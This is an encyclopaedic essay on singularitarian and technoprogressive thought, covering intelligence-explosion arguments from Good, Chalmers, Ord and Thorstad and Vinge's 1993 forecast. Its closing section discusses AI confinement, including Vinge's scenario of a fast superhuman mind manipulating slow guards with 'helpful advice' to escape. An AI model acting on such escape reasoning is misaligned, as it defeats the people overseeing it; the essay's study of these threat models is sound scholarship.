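# Singularitarian Thought and the Technoprogressive Movement: Claims, Critics and Influence on Ideas about AI

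## Who the singularitarians and technoprogressives are

Singularitarians believe that people will probably build machines more intelligent than themselves within decades. They call this event the technological singularity, expect it to transform human life, and think people should act now to make it turn out well. Technoprogressivism is a political position on radical technology in general. Technoprogressives believe that new technology frees people only when democratic institutions regulate it and everyone shares in the benefits. Both movements grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, limited intelligence and other biological constraints.

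### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0. Writers on technology borrowed the word for a hypothetical time when greater-than-human intelligence or runaway technical progress changes human affairs beyond prediction or control. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted their different uses of the word into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" one.

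The school of accelerating change argues that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. This makes the recent past a poor guide to the future, though people intuitively expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives. In the strong version of this view, progress follows smooth and usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when artificial intelligence will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that growth rates will stay finite, though steep enough to look vertical to an unenhanced human being.

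The event-horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer cannot see. The school holds that human brains have produced all technical progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play chess as well as it did. The illustration has a limit, because a weak player who cannot predict the moves can still bet sensibly on who will win. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" in this sense, and his 1983 article in the magazine *Omni* is the earliest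 use that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction records.

The third school expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines that help to design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good argued for it in 1965. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Under the strong claim, an explosion requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, one initial improvement yields about ten in total before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred, and the rounds keep growing until some physical limit stops them.

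The core claims are broadly compatible, but the strong versions contradict each other, so people who all expect the singularity can disagree about what can be forecast. Moore's law is the observation that the computing power of chips doubles every eighteen months to two years. Someone writing in 2007 who used the slower figure could count 46 doublings by 2099 and predict that computers would then be about 70 trillion times as powerful. The strong accelerating change claim supports this kind of forecast. But the two-year figure reflects the pace of human engineers. Suppose machines overtake those engineers in 2050. If the strong explosion claim is right, the doublings would then come faster, and computers would reach that power decades before 2099. If the strong horizon claim is right, there is no basis for predicting any figure for 2099.

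Authors often mix these senses. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, began with the acceleration of progress during the twentieth century, then gave the creation of superhuman intelligence as the cause of the coming break. A glossary circulated by the philosopher Max More (2001) combines acceleration and the horizon in one definition, in which development "accelerates enormously", so that "nothing beyond that time can reliably be conceived". Yudkowsky found such mixtures annoying. He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he encountered among people who had picked up the idea third-hand, that some unspecified huge thing is going to happen to computer enthusiasts. The distinction matters in practice because evidence that chips are improving on schedule supports the first school but has no bearing on the threshold in the third.

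### Von Neumann's remark

Histories of the idea usually begin with the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote the memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology kept advancing faster and how "the mode of human life" was changing. Humanity seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in its history, after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

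The remark is a single sentence in a paragraph about von Neumann's fear that civilisation might lose interest in abstract science. Ulam put the preceding sentence in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words but not this one, so it is a paraphrase, and either man may have supplied the word "singularity". The sentence does not mention computers or intelligence. An "essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both mathematicians would have known that, but it is unclear whether they meant more than a figure of speech. In a letter of December 1957, now among the papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1957), Ulam had described his first draft as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes.

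Later writers have read more into Ulam's sentence than it supports. Kurzweil quoted it as von Neumann's, left out the words about the mode of human life, and took it to mean that progress is exponential. The sentence makes the weaker claim that progress is accelerating, which it could do without being exponential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), he wrote that von Neumann "seemingly alludes" to a coming discontinuity, but that the specific prediction about self-improving machines first appears clearly in Good. That seems right. The remark concerns acceleration and the horizon, and it is not evidence that von Neumann expected an intelligence explosion.

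### The word "singularitarian"

Mark Plus, a writer in the Californian transhumanist circle known as the Extropians, coined "singularitarian" in 1991. A surviving copy of the Extropians' word list, titled *Lexicon of Terms*, defines the word as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity".

Yudkowsky wanted the word for a movement he was setting out to build. By his own account, which the Alignment Forum preserves, he asked Plus for ownership of the term and received it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and works to that end". Believing that a singularity was possible, or even probable, was no longer enough. Yudkowsky quoted the older definition in a slightly different form, as one who "advocates the idea" that technical progress will cause a singularity,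 so Plus's definition may also have required advocacy. On either wording, the term had described an opinion and now described a commitment. The Extropian word list soon carried both meanings. By December 2001, More counted the term among the obvious ones still missing from his own glossary.

In 2005 Kurzweil loosened the definition again, applying "singularitarian" to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, whether or not they act on it. Kurzweil's book reached a far larger public than Yudkowsky's web page, and Yudkowsky did little to defend the page, since he came to regard everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". The encyclopaedia entry *Singularitarianism* on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, notes that some people now use the word for anyone who predicts a singularity. It adds that Yudkowsky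 once proposed, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

Few people have wanted the label "singularitarian" in any sense, as Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) noted when it recommended "transhumanism" instead. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* is an exception. Its author prints "singularitarian" on his business card and uses the word for a set of views about artificial general intelligence (AI without the narrow specialisation of earlier systems). Because the word's meaning has shifted so much, a critic who attacks "the singularitarians" may mean Yudkowsky's activists, Kurzweil's readers, or everybody who expects superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task). An objection that is fair to one of these groups may not apply to the others.

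### From the Extropians to two currents

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, apparently before anyone else, for the belief that humanity can transcend itself. More gave it its modern sense in 1990, when he applied it to philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. His own version, extropianism, was largely libertarian and took shape in California from the late 1980s. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. According to Bostrom, More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992.

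The group's politics showed in its official principles, which included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", the free-market idea that good arrangements emerge without a planner. Max More later backed away from spontaneous order and replaced it with "open society". Bostrom judged that the institute's email list probably mattered more than its conferences, and many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg were regulars. Singularitarians recognised that they came out of this community. Yudkowsky wrote of a fascination with technology "that we inherited from the transhumanists". In the same document, he complained that several transhumanist philosophies were founded on selfishness, which he attributed to an overreaction against communism.

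Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organisation that would include transhumanists of all political views and that universities might take seriously, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. It was loosely organised for its first few years. In 2001 James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, met Bostrom and the philosopher Mark Walker and became the association's secretary. Under Hughes it adopted a constitution and built up local groups, and Bostrom put its membership at about 3,000, in more than 100 countries, by 2005. According to the journalist William Saletan, the association moved left to a centre-left position after a struggle in 2004, mostly between libertarians and left-liberals. It took the name Humanity+ in 2008.

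Singularitarians and technoprogressives formed separate institutions in the early 2000s. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It first worked on how to create superintelligence, and soon turned to how to make it safe. Hughes wanted transhumanists to care about who would get the new technologies and who would regulate them. He set out a "democratic transhumanism" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the think tank that became the main base for such views, opened the same year. The Technoprogressive Declaration formally stated the position in 2014. The two groups always overlapped. Bostrom worked with Hughes on the World Transhumanist Association while writing about the dangers of superintelligence, and he observed in 2005 that transhumanists were divided over whether any sudden change from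 AI was likely.

### What they share and where they part

Singularitarians of Yudkowsky's kind and technoprogressives share several beliefs that most people in 2000 would have found strange. They think technology may soon change human bodies and minds far more deeply than medicine has so far, and they don't consider this a violation of nature or an offence against God. They think the result could be very good or very bad, depending partly on what people do beforehand. They also agree, at least in principle, that everyone should benefit. Technoprogressives put fair distribution at the centre of their position. Yudkowsky made a shared fate part of his definition of a singularitarian, which excludes anyone who tries to cause a singularity in the hope of becoming the first superhuman mind and leaving everyone else behind.

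The two groups disagree about how to secure that shared outcome. Yudkowsky argued in the *Principles* that forces on the scale of a superintelligence would treat all human beings alike, and that the ideological differences between them "wouldn't raise a blip". If so, the decisive work is technical, and arguments about health insurance or patents distract from it. Technoprogressives see no reason to expect that a technology will be distributed fairly by default. In their view, the distribution of its burdens and benefits depends on the institutions that exist when it arrives, so accountable government and equal access have to come first, for gene therapy and brain implants as much as for AI. Much of this disagreement depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff of a few days would leave parliaments no time to act, and the goals built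 into the first such machine would determine nearly everything. If takeoff lasts twenty years and involves thousands of firms, ownership, law and public spending will shape the result at every stage. Neither side can assume the speed that suits its argument. The technical problem would also remain in a slow takeoff, since elected governments would still need machines that do what they are supposed to do.

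Many people expect an intelligence explosion but belong to neither group. They need not want one, expect a sudden leap, or share any view about ageing, immortality or Extropian politics. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts a slow takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely", according to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the differences between a singularity*. Others approach the subject through the economics of research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. Better software can be in use as soon as someone trains a new model, whereas more chips require new factories, so the software loop will probably close first. It might be strong enough to drive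 an explosion by itself. If it is not, an explosion could still happen later, once AI systems also design or build chips.

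## I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

Irving John Good was a British statistician who helped Alan Turing break German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In a 1959 report on perceptrons, an early type of artificial neural network, he imagined putting a good enough machine to work on "designing an even better machine". In a passage that Stafforini reproduces, Good wrote that an "explosion" would then occur, that it might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, dates the idea to the years after 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate a perceptron, but the 1959 report is slightly earlier.

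### Good's paragraph and its proviso

The famous version of the argument is one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition Barrat quotes in full. Good then added a single premise, that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

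The first step is sound. If people designed the machine, and it can design better machines than people can, it can design a better machine than itself. But an explosion requires each successor to improve on itself as well, for many rounds, and nothing in the paragraph guarantees that the improvements will stay large or come quickly. Good also moved from what the machine could do to what would happen, without asking whether the machine or its owners would want a successor.

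Whether anyone could build the first ultraintelligent machine is a separate question. Good expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the money. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

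Good's claim about the last invention would hold only if the machine were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote the paragraph nearly always cut this condition, though Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* keeps it. The condition suggests that Good expected people to have to ask the machine how to control it, rather than work that out for themselves. Its answer would then be only as trustworthy as the machine already was.

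Good later became more pessimistic about the outcome. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and he supplied a biographical note, written in the third person, that nobody read out at the ceremony. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat. According to the note, Good "now suspects" that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Pendleton remembered this as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion, but in the note Good gave up only the hope that it would save people, and he seems to have still expected the explosion itself.

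### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

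1. Before long, unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so the conclusion is compatible with a takeoff that lasts a generation. He defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be close to trivial if "defeater" covered everything that could prevent a singularity.

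He gave two arguments that AI will exist. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. To get from AI to AI+, he argued that someone will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible. Brain simulation may not be, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, but simulated researchers on fast hardware could help to find a method that is extendible.

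The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument with its missing assumption stated. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total increase never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

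Chalmers also tried to remove the word "intelligence" from the argument, because many psychologists doubt that it names a single measurable thing. He argued that if some specific ability amplifies itself, as when better programmers build systems that are better still at programming, then any other ability that rises with it will explode too. It is an open question which abilities those are, but he found the claim more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

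Chalmers's obstacles follow from this version of the argument. An explosion might fail for structural reasons, because humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, cannot build anything cleverer than themselves, or would get diminishing returns. Programming ability might improve enormously without much effect on the abilities people care about. There might also be defeaters, which include bad circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage, and a lack of motivation. People might refuse to build AI+, governments might ban it, and AI+ systems might conclude that creating successors is against their own interests. Chalmers considered motivation the most likely defeater. But when he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not attempt one, because a foreign power might then get there first. Good had given the same reason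 for his pessimism in 1998.

### The mathematics of feedback

The contrast between steady and shrinking gains can be stated more exactly. Let S be the quality of AI software and R the total research done on it so far, with units chosen so that both start at 1. Suppose S = R^r. The exponent r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times the software doubles in quality when cumulative research doubles. "Quality" here means efficiency, so if S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI research in a year. Once AI systems do all the research, research labour is therefore proportional to S.

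To double S, the researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r). It follows that each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. But twice as much labour is now available to do that research. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, three values of r give very different results:

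| r | Length of the first four doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 years | Infinite |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years | Infinite |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

At r = 0.5, software quality keeps rising, but only linearly. At r = 1 it grows exponentially. At r = 2 the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, 1 / (1 − 2^(−1/2)), or about 3.4 years. The sum is finite for every r above 1, so on paper S passes every finite level before a fixed date. Its graph has a vertical asymptote at that date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

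The result depends on r staying constant, and it concerns the amount of research labour more than how clever the researchers are. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore describes models of this type as a "labour explosion". He regards them as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent, and would do so if that worked better. (Ord uses the letter r for a different exponent, in the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability. His exponent equals 2 − 1/r in the notation used here, so the two pass the critical value of 1 together.)

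### Solomonoff's four years and Ord's theorem

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, considered an extreme case in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). In Ord's retelling, engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems then take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months, and the total time for all the doublings, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years. The times halve because every doubling requires the same amount of work. In the formula above, this is the limit in which r is infinite and ideas never get harder to find. Real chip-making has needed more and more labour and money to keep up the pace, so the four years is not a forecast. Solomonoff's actual timetable was much looser. He expected a general theory of problem solving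 sometime between 1986 and 2035, and self-improving machines five to ten years later.

Chalmers calls Solomonoff's scenario a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, because a machine can think faster without thinking better. The two would reinforce each other. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both exceed every finite level within the same four years.

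Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better system could help immediately. Real improvement comes in rounds. Someone has to design a new model and train it before it can contribute to the next, and Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Let T_n be the time the nth round takes and A_n the capability at the end of it. His theorem is that capability reaches a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

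- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite.
- A_n eventually passes every finite level.

He names the requirement on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many ever shorter distances. The generation times must add up to a finite total. Otherwise, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, the total gain by then is finite. If the requirement is met, the gains can be small, and can even shrink, provided their sum has no upper limit. Generation times can approach zero without meeting the requirement. For example, rounds that take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on have an infinite total length.

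Neither condition makes up for a shortfall in the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of the starting time and multiplies capability A by 2^A, but there is no singularity. The second does reach a singularity, although its nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of the starting time and adds only 1/n to capability. Whether a process has a singularity is, however, a poor guide to how soon anything dramatic happens. If both processes start with a capability of 1 and a first round of one year, the first passes a number with more than 600 digits in about 25 months. The second takes about a century to get there, and its capability is still only about 70 after fifty years.

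Many models leave out a class of growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite at every date, so it never reaches a singularity. Ord's simplest example is dA/dt = A log A, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising as A grows. This would arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn from each other. The solution is a double exponential, A_0^(e^t), where A_0 is the starting level. If A_0 is 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two, and a 21-digit number after three.

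This class is narrow for continuous equations, because raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings back the asymptote. It becomes the normal case when rounds have a fixed length. If each round takes a month and adds the square of current capability, capability that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five months. It never becomes infinite, though the continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity at the end of the first month.

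Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes the system capable, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Better training methods take months to develop, and a new technology for printing chips takes decades. He therefore expects any faster-than-exponential growth to stop short of a singularity. His argument against infinite growth is convincing, but it doesn't establish how short generation times could become.

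### Do diminishing returns stop the explosion?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (David Thorstad, 2024) is the most detailed philosophical attack on the growth assumptions. Thorstad granted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubted that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond the average person's.

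Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest take increasingly long to catch. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by devoting vastly more people and money to it. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI systems would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems that remain.

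The best reply is that r already accounts for this. At r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before, so ideas get harder to find, but growth still accelerates because each doubling also supplies 100% more labour. Thorstad's example is also less discouraging than it looks. Chips went through about 21 two-year doublings from 1971 to 2014, and an eighteenfold increase in effort over that period means that each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the last. If faster chips could have supplied researchers in proportion to their speed, the added labour would have far outweighed the added difficulty. Chips are not AI software, but Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think that r is probably above 1 for AI software too.

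Thorstad makes a better point about whether r would stay there. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average human. The difference between them seemed small to him, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are fair. The first also applies to estimates of r from past data, which cannot rule out a later fall, much as world population growth sped up for centuries and then slowed. Ord similarly concluded from the mathematics that, without strong assumptions about how returns change, measurements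 over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity. Such measurements also cannot justify confidence that r will fall in time to prevent a large rise.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities behind it. Over decades in which computing power grew exponentially, programs that play chess and Go, forecast the weather or predict how proteins fold improved at best linearly. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he finds implausible. But whether the growth looks linear depends partly on the scale. Chess programs improve steadily in Elo points, which are logarithmic, and Ord points out that the same record is exponential if one measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent. "A thousand times more intelligent" therefore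 has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale, although this does not prove that intelligence has grown exponentially. Thorstad can reasonably ask his opponents to specify a scale, but his claim that intelligence grows slowly requires one too. Measuring work, such as how many human researchers it would take to match a given set of machines, avoids much of the problem.

Thorstad bases these objections on the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which he thinks nobody has provided for long periods of such growth. How much evidence is needed depends on the claim. He notes that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and considers this too slow for an intelligence explosion as most writers understand it. It would still fit comfortably within the "decades" that Chalmers allowed between AI+ and AI++. Thorstad has a strong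 case against confidence in hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude, but a much weaker one against this slower growth.

### Bottlenecks and the environment

A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the remaining tenth. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the whole algorithm would run only ten times as fast. AI research may have several such bottlenecks. Making more chips requires building factories and power supplies, and transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

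Eth and Davidson examined two bottlenecks that would remain even if AI systems worked only on software. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They argued that both limits would ease as the software improved, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. This is a good answer for the early rounds of improvement, but Ord's argument about generation times implies that it gets weaker as training times approach whatever minimum they have.

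Such a bottleneck limits the speed-up, but the limit may be high. In Thorstad's example, research could still go ten times as fast. If AI sped up its own development tenfold, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of AI progress. Ord considers that dangerously fast because safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond might not speed up to match.

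François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, had a more basic objection. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published in November 2017, he argued that people who expect an explosion misunderstand intelligence. He summarised intelligence as "situational", a description Florent Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. In his view, a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and most human intelligence is in the civilisation rather than in anyone's head. Chollet thought the environment is currently the bottleneck. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more.

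Yudkowsky replied within ten days, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of his Singularity Institute. Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower giving its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The comparison is effective because humans and chimpanzees began with much the same natural environment, and people built the civilisation that Chollet credits with most of their intelligence. Yudkowsky also mentioned how fast Go programs had recently improved without redesigning themselves. This example is weaker, because a Go program can play millions of practice games inside a computer, and few problems in the outside world allow anything similar.

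Another reply accepts most of what Chollet said. Chalmers had already allowed for greater-than-human intelligence in the form of a brain embedded in ever more sophisticated surroundings. If intelligence belongs to the whole system of researchers, tools and shared knowledge, then that system can improve itself, and AI systems can be part of it. They can read much of what civilisation has written down, and large numbers of them can work together. Chollet's view makes it less plausible that a single brilliant AI working in isolation would start an explosion, but it is a weak argument against an explosion that takes place across an entire research industry.

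The remaining part of the objection is that learning about the world takes time. Hendrik Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a more intelligent scientist chooses better hypotheses to test, but each experiment takes just as long. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each test took one. Luuk built the fixed testing time into the model, so the simulations illustrate his argument more than they confirm it. He also acknowledges that purely digital work largely escapes this bottleneck. Much AI research is digital, although its experiments still take computing time. The objection is therefore more serious for the claim that a new superintelligence would master biology or manufacturing within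 days than for the claim that AI could rapidly improve AI.

### Large rises without infinite growth

Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models believes capability will become infinite. Physicists often take a singularity in an equation as a sign that some neglected effect must take over before that point, and he suggests reading the AI models the same way. A vertical asymptote can also result from the scale used, even when nothing about the system itself is infinite. For example, if a machine's reliability reaches 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite.

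He himself expects an explosion in phases. Human researchers first improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI systems take over the work, generation times fall towards machine speed, and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once generation times can fall no further, growth continues at a new, much faster exponential rate. Finally, capability levels off as the systems approach the limits of their hardware, training data or basic design. This plateau may be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows and still be far above the human level.

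The arithmetic of r supports the same conclusion. At r = 2, software would improve about a thousandfold in ten doublings, which take 3.3 years. If progress then stopped, the infinite part of the curve would never happen, but the thousandfold improvement would remain. A large improvement in a short time does not even require r above 1. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, so growth keeps slowing. If the first doubling takes a year, ten take almost 25 years, but if a huge number of AI researchers complete the first in a month, ten take about two years. Eth and Davidson expect a workforce that large. They argue that soon after AI can do all of the research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

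## Vernor Vinge's 1993 lecture and its thirty-year forecast

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a 900-word piece about it in *Omni*, part of which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints. He wrote that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as impossible to see past as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He thought science fiction writers like himself could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

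Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* gave a year for the event and an account of how it would come about, both of which that passage lacks. It was a talk for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the event or confine the result, and he proposed improving people as an alternative to building superhuman machines.

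### Four routes and a hardware curve

Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. But he wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, so a hardware problem would hold up all three.

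Vinge based his dates mainly on the trend in computer hardware, but in 1993 nobody knew how much computing power a mind requires. He described a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a gap of a thousand takes 20 years and closing a gap of ten billion takes 66.

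Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030, is close to the majority's. Yet he expected the software to be tricky, and thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. That reasoning suggests later dates than Moravec's, but Vinge's range ends two years earlier.

### Prevention and confinement

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because of competition. Advances in automation bring economic, military and even artistic advantages, so a country that bans one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". The argument works well against a ban in one country but is weaker against an agreement among all of them, because a machine that its makers can't control gives them no lasting advantage, and governments that understood this would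 have a reason to monitor each other.

Fear could also make things worse. In 1998 Vinge imagined two states with rival military projects, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently. They spy on each other with steadily better technology and take greater risks as the race enters its final hours. He thought such a race might cause human extinction.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement was impractical. He asked his audience to imagine themselves as prisoners in a house, with masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoners would have almost two years to consider each minute of the masters' time, and would eventually offer some "helpful advice" that would also let them out. He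 also thought built-in rules would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

The house example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the guards have no help. The guards would be in a better position if they had other fast machines they could trust to check the advice. On the other hand, the example involves only extra speed, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight, and he called a similar gap between people and their successors "strong superhumanity". A strongly superhuman prisoner might find ways out that the guards could not imagine.

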